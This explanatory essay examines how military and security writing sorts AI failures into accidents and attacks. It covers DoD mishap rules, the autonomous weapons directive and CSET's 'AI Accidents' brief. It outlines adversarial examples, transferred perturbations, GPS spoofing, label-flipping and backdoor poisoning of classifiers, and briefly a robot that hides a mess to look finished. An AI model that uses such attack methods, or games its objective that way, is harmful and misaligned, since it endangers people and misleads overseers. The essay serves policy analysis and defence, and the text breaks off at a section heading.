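# Adversarial attack or accident: how military and security writing classifies AI failures

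## What counts as an accident and what counts as an attack

Armed forces and security agencies that use artificial intelligence classify its failures as accidents or attacks. An accident is harm that nobody intended. An attack is an act by an adversary meant to make a system fail or misbehave. The classification affects who investigates, what the makers must test before the next version is deployed, whose budget pays for the repair, and who takes the blame. Machine learning failures are often hard to classify because bad weather, an enemy's trick, and a clerk's mistake in preparing data can all produce the same wrong output.

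A hypothetical drone sends its camera feed to an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. Over a country road, the classifier labels a bus "military truck", and the operator relies on the label and fires. The error could have any of three causes, and the operator's screen would look the same in each case. Low sun may have glanced off the roof of the bus and washed out the details. Somebody may have painted a pattern on the roof, designed to push the classifier towards "truck". Or the roof may have been plain and the light good, but several hundred of the classifier's training photographs showed buses labelled "truck".

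### How a classifier learns, and how it goes wrong

To build a model that recognizes a bus, engineers collect and label pictures and run a training algorithm over them, instead of writing a rule themselves. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the brightness values of a picture into one score per category. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the right label. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the collection many times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the vocabulary of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model processes new pictures without labels.

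Training adjusts the model's weights only to lower the loss on the training photographs. If the trucks in those photographs mostly stood on dirt and the buses on asphalt, using the color of the ground may lower the loss about as well as using the shape of the vehicle, and the weights may come to depend on ground color. Engineers don't choose this dependence and can't easily detect it by inspecting the weights.

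The high confidence that often comes with a wrong label has a simple source. Many classifiers turn their scores into percentages by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two categories, a score of 5 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the result is

p(truck) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.98

The shares always add up to 100 percent, even for a picture unlike anything in the training collection. The formula still divides the total between truck and bus and does not flag the picture as strange. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described the models of that time as often overconfident. It also listed strange stop signs that can appear in ordinary life: on an LED display, on a shirt, on the side of a bus, and upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

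The glare belongs here. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution for data from another time, place or set of conditions than the training data, and a blazing roof is out-of-distribution if the photographers only worked on cloudy days. (An unaltered picture that a model reliably gets wrong also has a name, natural adversarial example.)

### Where an adversary gets in

Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same mathematics the other way, holding the weights fixed and changing the picture. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term adversarial example, looked for the smallest change δ to a picture x that makes the model f give the label the attacker wants:

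minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = "truck"

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change. An attacker without a copy of the target model can train a substitute, work out the change on that, and try it on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues report that such changes often carry over. They also describe how Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea outdoors, using black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier. The painted roof is an attack of this kind. It works through the input, since the camera works properly and records a real roof.

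An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration can be obvious, and making it may take no mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarize, examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, and attackers had made most of them by cropping, masking or blurring images. Poor compression also blurs images, so an investigator may be unable to tell from the image alone whether the blurring was deliberate.

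Spoofing acts a step earlier, by sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. If the drone finds its position by satellite, a transmitter on the ground can imitate the satellites and shift the drone's computed position by a few kilometers, so that the operator matches a correct picture to the wrong road. Christina Clausnitzer of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in a briefing recorded in the FAA's *GPS Interference* that the signals are vulnerable because they are faint and carry no authentication, and most devices use whatever signal they receive.

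Spoofing is deliberate by definition, but jamming, which drowns out the signal, can come from an enemy, a faulty transmitter or a solar flare. The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency*, a guide for airport operators, acknowledges that an event's category often depends on which group handles it. Radio engineers tend to classify an event as interference when a cyber team would call it a cyber-attack.

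Data poisoning happens earlier still, when an adversary corrupts part of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If the adversary can change only the labels, this is called label flipping. A more elaborate form plants a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that works normally but opens for someone wearing a particular piece of jewelry.

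Mislabeling the buses therefore counts as poisoning only if somebody did it on purpose. A careless contractor and an infiltrator could produce the same file, and training on it would produce the same model. But the NIST vocabulary covers only the infiltrator's file, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

### Safety and security

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from unintended harm and "security" for protection from deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

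The best argument in military and security writing for separating accidents from attacks comes from sending messages. Noise on a line can garble a message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This catches noise but not a forger, who can change the text and compute a new checksum to match. To detect forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

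A remedy for an accident may do little against an attack. Suppose the drone must circle the vehicle and photograph it from ten directions before the operator may act on a label. Glare depends on the angle of the sun, so it will probably be gone from most of the pictures. A painted pattern stays on the vehicle, and attackers have methods for designing patterns that still work from different viewpoints.

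Accidents and attacks also differ in frequency. Suppose glare causes a mistake in one picture out of 100,000. A safety engineer can multiply that rate by the number of pictures and the damage per mistake, then judge whether the expected damage is tolerable. An adversary who discovers a pattern with the same effect can paint it on every bus in a province, and the earlier rate then no longer predicts how often mistakes will occur.

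Some academic literature separates safety from security by the direction of the harm rather than by intent. As Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020) describe it in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, safety keeps the system from harming its environment, and security keeps the environment from harming the system. *Safety & Security*, a booklet from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, combines direction with intent. It defines safety as protecting the surroundings from an object, such as a circular saw, and security as protecting the object from malicious attack from outside. By direction alone, every version of the bus strike is a safety failure, since a drone killed people on the ground, and the version with the painted roof is also a security failure.

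ISO/IEC Guide 51, a widely used standard, defines safety without reference to intent. As Singhal (2026) reports in *The Conscience Fallacy*, it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and expects designers to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. On that reading, a designer who can foresee painted roofs has a safety duty to deal with them. Singhal also points out a difference that talk of accidents and adversaries tends to hide, which is that society decides how much risk is tolerable, while a system's owner writes its security policy. An armed force could operate its drone within its own security policy and still expose bus passengers to a risk the public would not accept.

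The two professions also work differently day to day. Menon and Vidalis observe that safety law stresses preventing accidents while security law focuses heavily on detection and forensics, partly because an accident is usually visible at once and a breach can continue unnoticed. Poisoned data fits neither approach well, because the intrusion is as hard to notice as any other breach and its first visible sign may look like an ordinary crash.

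Some languages use one word for both safety and security. German has *Sicherheit*, and Spiekermann lists Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish words that do the same. The Chinese *anquan* (安全) can also mean either, and Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that some analysts write "safety/security" where the context does not settle which is meant. For years senior Chinese leaders called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan reads them as mostly meaning national security and sovereign control. The English version of China's 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework uses "safety" throughout, but according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the Chinese word often blurs extreme risks from AI with the cybersecurity of models and the control of political content. An English reader who assumes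 the word refers to accidents may therefore be badly wrong.

### Attempts to join the two

Some engineers think dividing accidents from attacks does more harm than good. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) shifted the analysis from the threat as the cause of a loss to the structure that let the system drift into a vulnerable state.

The analyst starts with the unacceptable losses, works back to the commands that could produce them, and then lists the possible causes, deliberate and accidental together. For example, an airliner's automatic brakes should engage on landing, but they could dangerously fail to do so if the controller has wrong information and treats the aircraft as still airborne. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, a sensor may have failed, or an adversary may be feeding in a false wheel speed. The analyst lists all three as possible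 causes of the same missing command.

Analyzing accidents and attacks together is attractive because some remedies work against both. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program by driving them too fast, and a mechanical limiter on the rotors would guard against a worm or a programming error. *SAFE and Secure* describes another joint method, in which analysts also record an error's immediate effect separately from its cause. In machine learning, Hendrycks and colleagues divided robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working on unusual, degraded or hostile inputs, into robustness to rare events and robustness to adversaries. They suggested that training against worst-case attacks might also help systems handle the most extreme rare events.

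The case for treating accidents and attacks together is strong for a barrier like the limiter, which works whatever data come in. It is weaker for barriers that rely on data, and the checksum is a counterexample. Most protections around a classifier also rely on data. The shared list of causes is therefore useful, but someone still has to check whether each remedy would work against an opponent who knows about it.

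### Three questions inside one

Asking whether a failure was an accident or an attack combines three questions: who caused it, what weakness made it possible, and whether the system's user, here the drone's operator, intended the resulting harm.

| What happened | Who caused the failure | What weakness made it possible | Did the operator intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the roof | Nobody | Too few glaring roofs in the training pictures | No |
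| Painted roof | An adversary | Weights that depend on patterns a painter can supply | No |
| Wrong labels from a careless contractor | The contractor, by mistake | Nobody checked the labels | No |
| Wrong labels from an infiltrator | An adversary | Nobody checked the labels | No |

The two rows about labels differ only in who was responsible. Both remedies start with checking the labels, though a check against an infiltrator has to be harder to fool. The glare and the paint may share more of a weakness than the table suggests if both disturb some detail that the model relies on too heavily, but this would have to be tested by experiment. Analysts sort weaknesses in various ways. One scheme, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the categories of robustness, specification and assurance.

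The last column is "No" in every row, but it distinguishes these cases from one in which the operator knows that the vehicle is a bus and fires anyway. That operator intended the harm, and the classifier may have worked perfectly. The column also separates the operator's intention from everyone else's. If the painter wanted the passengers dead, the strike was not an accident, even though the operator meant them no harm. If the painter thought the parked bus was empty and only wanted the enemy to waste a missile on it, but people were asleep inside, then the painter attacked the classifier and the deaths were also an accident.

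Each question needs different evidence. Evidence of the operator's intention comes from orders, logs and testimony. Finding out who caused the failure may take intelligence work, and investigators may never find out. The model's weakness is usually the easiest to study, because an engineer with a copy of the model can photograph more roofs in different light and count its mistakes without first learning whether anyone had painted the roof.

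## The Pentagon's mishap instruction and its autonomous weapons directive

US military units often have to decide whether an enemy caused a failure before anyone has investigated it. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), or DoDI 6055.07, governs this early decision. "Mishap" is the official term for an unplanned event that causes injury, illness or damage. Each service applies the instruction through its own rules, such as Department of the Air Force Instruction 91-204.

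The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or DoD Directive 3000.09, is a separate rule that covers the design, testing and approval of weapons that can find or engage targets with some independence from their operators. An armed drone can fall under both rules. The mishap instruction usually excludes events caused by enemy action from the accident system, but the directive treats enemy action as one of many causes of failure that designers have to prepare for.

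### How an event becomes a mishap

The mishap instruction has nine steps, starting with a flow chart. A unit first checks whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage. If it did, the unit then asks, "Was the outcome of the event intended?" If the answer is no, the event is a mishap.

The chart doesn't specify whose intention counts. When a truck drives over a buried mine, the driver didn't intend the explosion, but the person who buried the mine did. The more sensible reading is that only the US side's intention counts. Otherwise enemy attacks would already drop out at the flow chart, and a later exemption for them would be pointless. (This argument isn't conclusive, because the exemption list overlaps with the flow chart elsewhere, for example by exempting deliberate damage during weapons tests.)

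In the second step, the unit compares the event with a list of 21 exemptions. One covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", and another covers the results of sabotage, terrorism, vandalism and crime. If an exemption applies, the procedure ends, but the unit must still follow federal workplace rules for reporting injuries to its own people on duty.

The enemy-action exemption also covers maneuvers in response to a threat that was only perceived. If a pilot hits a ridge while trying to evade a missile that was never fired, the crash is exempt. But suspected friendly fire stays in the mishap system, so when soldiers die in a firefight, their unit can't close the matter by assuming that the enemy shot them.

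The safety investigation is only the seventh step, so someone must decide whether enemy action caused the mishap before the investigators who might discover the cause have started work. This is easy when there is a bullet hole, but a false navigation signal may leave traces only in the drone's logs. The Department of Defense lets officials change a mishap's severity class as more data arrive, but the instruction has no similar provision for exemptions. It does require investigators who find that a crime caused the mishap to suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the authority that appointed them, which decides whether the safety investigation continues.

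Combat losses can reasonably be left out of mishap counts. The counts measure how safely the armed forces operate, and in a war they would mostly reflect enemy fire if they included every aircraft shot down. The most serious events are Class A mishaps, which involve a death, a permanent total disability, at least $2 million in damage or the loss of most kinds of aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, Senator Elizabeth Warren released figures in November 2025 showing that Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours had generally risen from 2020 to 2024. The Pentagon has since set up a task force on aviation mishaps. A trend like this would be much harder to interpret if the figures included losses to enemy action.

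### Failure in the autonomous weapons directive

In the directive, the Department of Defense defines "failure" as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform as designed. The possible causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications, enemy cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The original 2012 directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, already listed both coding errors and enemy cyber-attacks.

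The definition is broad because the directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which include the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, as well as unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A missile that hits the wrong house is an unintended engagement whether a programmer's mistake or an enemy's signal sent it there. The department requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not the lowest possible ones, while keeping the weapon able to do its job.

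The rules on design and testing also refer repeatedly to enemy action. Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The services must design any AI in them to withstand real-world conditions, adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must repeatedly check the software against cyber-attack, look for unexpected behavior, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new input data. The Pentagon's operational testing office then judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

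For safety engineering, the directive relies on MIL-STD-882E, the military's standard method for finding and reducing hazards. The standard defines a mishap as one or more events that lead to unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or environmental damage. "Unintentional" describes the harm, whereas "unplanned" in the mishap instruction describes the event. The standard makes no exemption for enemy action, so an engineer can count a crash caused by spoofing as a mishap even if the unit that lost the drone never reports one. As with the flow chart, though, it isn't clear whose intention counts, since the spoofer may have wanted the crash.

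MIL-STD-882E also treats software differently from hardware, because past data are a poor guide to how often a program will fail. Engineers instead decide how much design and testing work the software needs based on how much control it has over dangerous equipment and how severe the worst result would be. This suits adversarial failures fairly well, since an enemy can repeatedly trigger an error that would otherwise be rare.

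Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These officials check that testing covers possible enemy action. An approved weapon needs a new review if expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. A new spoofing technique could therefore require a new review of a weapon that has never had an accident.

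Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, are exempt from the review, and so are some supervised defenses against incoming attacks. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is in practice, because the Pentagon has shared little about which weapons have gone through it, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted.

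### One spoofed signal, three outcomes

Suppose an enemy transmitter imitates navigation satellites, as transmitters near real war zones do, and causes a US armed drone to miscalculate its position. The drone might fly into a hillside, or its operator might fire at an enemy position and hit US troops or villagers instead. The two rules classify these outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Mishap instruction | Autonomous weapons directive |
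|---|---|---|
| The drone hits a hillside | Probably exempt as enemy action | Failure, but no unintended engagement |
| The missile hits US troops | Stays in as suspected friendly fire | Failure and unintended engagement |
| The missile hits villagers | Unclear | Failure and unintended engagement |

The crash is only "probably" exempt because the Department of Defense's instruction doesn't define "direct action of an enemy" or mention spoofing. On a narrow reading, direct action means that the enemy physically hit something. The exemption's separate mention of maneuvering supports this, since a broad term would already have covered it. On a broad reading, the false signal caused the crash directly enough to qualify. The maneuvering clause can support this reading too, because it shows that the exemption covers crashes in which no enemy weapon touched the aircraft. The crash could also be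 exempt as sabotage, since that exemption covers harm "as a result of" sabotage or crime and doesn't require direct action.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so if an enemy uses spoofing to crash an unarmed surveillance drone into a hillside, the crash may be neither a mishap under the instruction nor a failure under the directive.

The strike on US troops is the clearest case. Under the instruction, it is friendly fire when US or friendly forces mistakenly kill or wound troops while fighting an enemy or firing at what they think is a hostile force. The drone's operator was firing at the enemy, and the spoofing doesn't change that. The incident therefore needs both a safety investigation and a legal investigation.

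Even this case would be less clear if an infiltrator had poisoned the training data so that the drone mistook US vehicles for enemy ones. That would look like sabotage, and the sabotage exemption has no exception for friendly fire. The instruction would still require a legal investigation, as it does for every incident that meets the definition of friendly fire. It also provides for a safety investigation of friendly fire, but a unit that applied the sabotage exemption in the second step might never reach that provision.

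The villagers are the hardest case to classify. The definition of friendly fire includes aid workers and some other civilians who accompany or operate with US forces, but not people who live nearby. The villagers' deaths could still be a mishap, since the instruction covers injuries to outsiders that the department's activities cause, and a death would make it Class A. The exemption applies only if the deaths came from the enemy's direct action, which poorly describes an American missile fired by an American operator.

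But the department put its friendly-fire exception inside the enemy-action exemption, perhaps because it thought the exemption could otherwise cover harm by US weapons. The exception may also be meant to keep cases open when nobody yet knows who fired, and the text fits both explanations. There is no such exception for civilians, so a strike that requires a safety investigation when it hits US troops may not require one when it hits a nearby village.

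### Who investigates, and who learns the result

After a friendly-fire incident, the service that suffers most of the losses normally runs the safety investigation. The combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for US forces in a region or for a type of mission, endorses the findings and orders the legal investigation. Safety investigators try to prevent the next mishap, while legal investigators collect evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and public release, and the same people can't do both jobs.

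An ordinary drone crash also requires a safety investigation if the damage reaches $50,000, and the loss of any aircraft, including a drone, requires a legal investigation. If the unit exempts the crash as enemy action, the instruction requires neither. Intelligence or operations staff may still examine the loss under other rules.

The classification also affects what the program office learns. This office manages a weapon's development and upkeep and is the most likely to get a flawed navigation system or classifier repaired. When a Class A or B mishap involves such a system, the safety report must include the program office's analysis of the hazards that contributed and recommendations for reducing them. Class B starts at $500,000 in damage, so a $300,000 drone that crashes without hurting anyone is a Class C mishap, which gets a safety investigation but doesn't require this analysis. The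 services must still have procedures for sending lessons from safety investigations to every affected organization, including any equipment changes to the program office. None of these requirements apply to a crash that is exempt as enemy action.

The directive makes up for some of this. It requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, and a new spoofing technique would plausibly count. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. But the directive has no procedure for investigating an individual incident, so a service could meet its monitoring duties without interviewing the operator of the drone that crashed.

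The instruction tells the services to send their completed friendly fire investigations to US Joint Forces Command, which was to keep a shared database of causes and work on preventing further incidents. The Pentagon closed that command in August 2011, about two months after it issued the instruction. The current text, last changed in 2019, still lists the command's phone number and doesn't name a successor.

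Safety investigations also have a legal protection called safety privilege. It covers what witnesses tell investigators under a promise of confidentiality, as well as the investigators' analysis, conclusions and recommendations. The department may use this material only to prevent mishaps and limit the harm they do. It can't use the material to discipline anyone or settle who is liable for damages, or release it under the Freedom of Information Act.

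Safety privilege is meant to get honest answers quickly. If a safety investigator explicitly promises confidentiality, a drone operator can admit to ignoring a navigation warning, and the department can't use that statement to punish the operator. Investigators can't routinely offer this promise to all witnesses. The privilege doesn't protect the admission if the operator repeats it to the legal investigators. When a unit exempts a crash as enemy action and no safety investigation follows, the operator has no such promise and has more reason to keep quiet.

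The drawback is secrecy. Only the chairs and senior minority members of the two congressional armed services committees can ask to read privileged reports, and they can't share the contents. The company that built the drone's software can see some of the material for a specific safety purpose if it signs a nondisclosure agreement, but not confidential witness statements unless it is directly supporting the investigation. Bereaved families and the public depend mainly on the legal investigation. Raw flight-recorder data aren't privileged, so outsiders might obtain the drone's recorded positions but not the investigators' explanation of why those positions were wrong.

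### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon had not revised the mishap instruction by early September 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, the Department of War, still included the 2011 version with its 2019 change.

The autonomous weapons directive is less settled than the mishap instruction. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that the memorandum orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which means by early September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is uncertain whether the update will keep the directive's broad definition of failure and its requirements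 to test against enemy action.

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He worried that a foreign adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, in order to get the host country to restrict US bases or flights. The attacker in this scenario wants the deaths to look like an American accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

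## The "AI Accidents" brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Five years before Senator Gallego's letter, Arnold and Toner (2021) described a similar deception in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They imagined insurgents who trick a US targeting system into marking school buses as enemy vehicles. Many people already worried about intentional misuse of AI, such as an enemy's drone swarms or a government's use of algorithms to discriminate by race. Arnold and Toner accepted that those risks were real, but argued that "unintended, accidental AI disasters are also an urgent concern".

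The brief contains twelve fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents, and eleven have no attacker. In one, a phone app misses skin cancers in Black patients because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. In another, navigation apps send drivers towards a wildfire because the evacuated roads are empty. The one scenario with an attacker involves school buses, and the brief puts it in the same category as the cancer app.

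### The painted school buses

In the scenario, the US Air Force builds Elendil, a program that finds enemy vehicles in overhead imagery faster and more accurately than human analysts. Insurgents steal its source code from a contractor's server and use it to design painted patterns that Elendil reliably labels "enemy" or "non-enemy". They paint the "non-enemy" patterns on the roofs of their own vehicles and the "enemy" patterns on several school buses in a poorly secured lot.

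The next morning, their leader's convoy moves out while the buses make their rounds. Elendil raises alerts, and Air Force analysts hastily order strikes on several of the buses. The strikes kill 140 children, and the convoy escapes unnoticed.

Most of this was plausible in 2021, after the road-sign experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, which Arnold and Toner cite. The theft is less convincing, because source code usually doesn't include a model's trained weights. Without the weights, the insurgents would have to design the patterns on a substitute model and hope they also worked on the original.

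The insurgents caused the failure, but several weaknesses made it possible. Elendil relied on patterns that could be reproduced with paint, the contractor failed to protect the code, and the analysts ordered strikes without confirming what the vehicles were. The analysts meant to kill insurgents and didn't intend the harm that followed. If only the Air Force's intention counts, the strikes were an accident.

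The label fits less well if the insurgents' intention also counts. They painted buses that would be full of children by morning, and the scenario leaves open whether they wanted the deaths or only a distraction. The convoy is even harder to call an accident. The paint on its roofs fooled Elendil the same way the paint on the buses did, but it only hid the vehicles, which is ordinary camouflage.

The difficulty is partly that the brief contrasts accidents with misuse, and an attack on an AI system is neither. The insurgents made somebody else's AI fail, rather than using AI to hurt people as the owner of a drone swarm does. Of the two categories, accidents are the closer match, because Elendil did something its makers and users didn't want.

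### Where the categories came from

The brief divides AI failures into three categories. In a robustness failure, an abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. For example, a power company's software wrecks turbines during a heat wave because it doesn't account for wear and tear. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

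Arnold and Toner credit this scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who published it in a September 2018 blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*. The scheme already covered adversaries. According to Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), the post described robustness research as work on distributional shift (a change that makes inputs differ from the training data), adversarial inputs, and unsafe exploration (when a system that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous).

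The word "accident" probably came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge when engineers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building a machine learning system. Amodei, Olah and colleagues supported work on security but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. Lin and colleagues likewise read the paper as separating accidents from security while acknowledging that the two are closely related.

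The 2016 paper set out five research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, cover up a mess instead of removing it, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. None of these failures requires an attacker. The DeepMind scheme puts two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, under robustness, along with adversarial inputs.

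The brief probably took the word "accident" from researchers who had set security aside, but its categories came from others who had included adversarial inputs. This may explain why the school buses appear in a brief about accidents. The source of the word is not certain, because Arnold and Toner cite the 2016 paper for a different point, the difficulty of understanding why AI systems act as they do.

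The strikes could count as an accident even by the 2016 paper's standards. Amodei and colleagues also defined accidents more broadly, as cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". Elendil's designers wanted it to find enemy vehicles, but it marked school buses. The narrower definition fits only if leaving Elendil vulnerable to painted roofs was an engineering mistake. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) explains, the original paper classified problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong, not by who triggered the failure.

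CSET's 2021 introductory series, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, also treats attacks as a safety problem. In the overview, CSET describes AI safety as research into the causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems. An attacker can intend behavior that the system's makers did not, so this definition covers both failures caused by glare and failures caused by an attacker's paint.

In a separate paper on robustness in the same series, CSET describes adversarial examples as a particularly challenging type of input. It starts with a simpler out-of-distribution input, a fish shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. People can see that a fish is different, but they can't always guess which inputs will look different to the model. An adversarial example exploits this, since it can look like an ordinary bus to a person while the classifier labels it as something else.

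By then, much of the research on robustness was about attackers. Toner and Acharya used citation links to find groups of papers related to AI safety. Three of the groups, with 6,154 papers in total, were on robustness, and the largest of these, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. They suggested that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their search method may have exaggerated the imbalance. They searched for terms including "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use that phrase in many other areas of machine learning.

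### Should the buses count as an accident?

Grouping the buses with accidents makes sense because engineers can often repair a weakness without knowing who or what will trigger it. In one of the brief's scenarios without an attacker, a US missile defense system mistakes unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors, and China retaliates. In both the glare and paint scenarios, software acts on a misleading image, and requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor might prevent both disasters.

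The brief also bases an accident scenario partly on a real cyberattack, which damaged a German steel mill. In the scenario, managers at a chip factory tell a program to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program overheats the machines that make the chips, so the line has nothing to package and never starts. Like the rotor limiter in the Stuxnet example, an independent temperature cutoff could protect the machines from either an attack or an accident.

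The argument against the grouping is that an adversary can adapt to the repair. In another scenario, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed that a power company's software reads. The data show a massive oversupply of electricity, so the software shuts down several plants and causes a regional blackout. The company then adds a filter for obviously erroneous data, which is a sensible fix for the engineer's mistake, but a saboteur who knew about the filter would send false data that looked normal.

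Past accidents are also a poor guide to future attacks, since the theft of Elendil's code could change its error rate overnight. Accident rates can also change suddenly without an attacker, which weakens this objection. In the brief's scenario about driverless taxis, engineers program the cars to brake when they detect a human face close to the windshield. When advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour appear on city buses, the taxis stop short near them and cause thousands of collisions, which no earlier record would have predicted. But the insurgents would probably look for a new pattern after a software update, and the concert promoter would have no reason to.

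Lin and colleagues would split the robustness category, assigning natural changes in conditions to safety, and adversarial inputs and poisoned data to security. This separation is useful in practice partly because training a model aggressively against attacks might reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A team that measured only Elendil's resistance to paint could make it worse at recognizing unpainted vehicles without noticing.

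Robustness is still a useful category for engineers, but "accident" is a poor name for the whole event because it describes what the Air Force intended and leaves out what the insurgents intended.

### Sharing reports of failures

The brief recommends that companies and governments share information about AI accidents and near misses. It offers as models the US National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation incidents and the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies and public agencies exchange intelligence about cyber threats. These models suit different kinds of failure. A public database lets every manufacturer learn from a crash, but a public report on the school buses could also show other insurgents a pattern that works. Arnold and Toner suggest protecting sensitive commercial information in the reports, but they don't discuss how to handle details that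 would help an attacker.

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University held a workshop on attacks against machine learning. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They found that efforts such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the 2021 brief had cited as a record of accidents, focused mainly on failures and misuse rather than intentional manipulation. Several participants from industry and government wanted to exchange information about attacks regularly, but no trusted forum existed for sharing it confidentially.

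An attack may also be recorded as an accident because nobody recognizes it. Musser and colleagues pointed out that detecting some attacks requires machine learning expertise that many cybersecurity teams lack, and that organizations may have little incentive to look for them. Investigators of the school-bus strikes might notice the strange paint in the imagery, but they would have to test it on Elendil to learn what it did.

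The workshop report treats weaknesses in AI as a security matter. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Elendil would qualify, since the Air Force presumably has at least an implicit policy against letting insurgents choose its targets. The participants recommended extending existing cybersecurity procedures to AI instead of creating separate ones.

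They also recognized that AI doesn't fit those procedures well. Programmers can often patch an ordinary software bug, but a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining or have no fix at all. Several participants thought that AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than ordinary bugs in some important respects. This supports the brief's decision to put the buses and the cancer app in the same category, because both have faults that come from training.

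It can also be hard to decide what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of people who wear sunglasses to make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify them. This alters the input on purpose, but it is hardly alarming, and the system may not be able to distinguish these people from those wearing sunglasses for the sun.

US anti-hacking law doesn't provide a clear definition either. Many provisions of the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend on unauthorized access to a computer, which many attacks on AI don't require. Stealing Elendil's code from the contractor's server would probably involve such access, but painting a bus wouldn't. The workshop participants saw no need to amend the law yet, partly because other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks on AI systems.

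### Attacks in the 2025 report on AI harm

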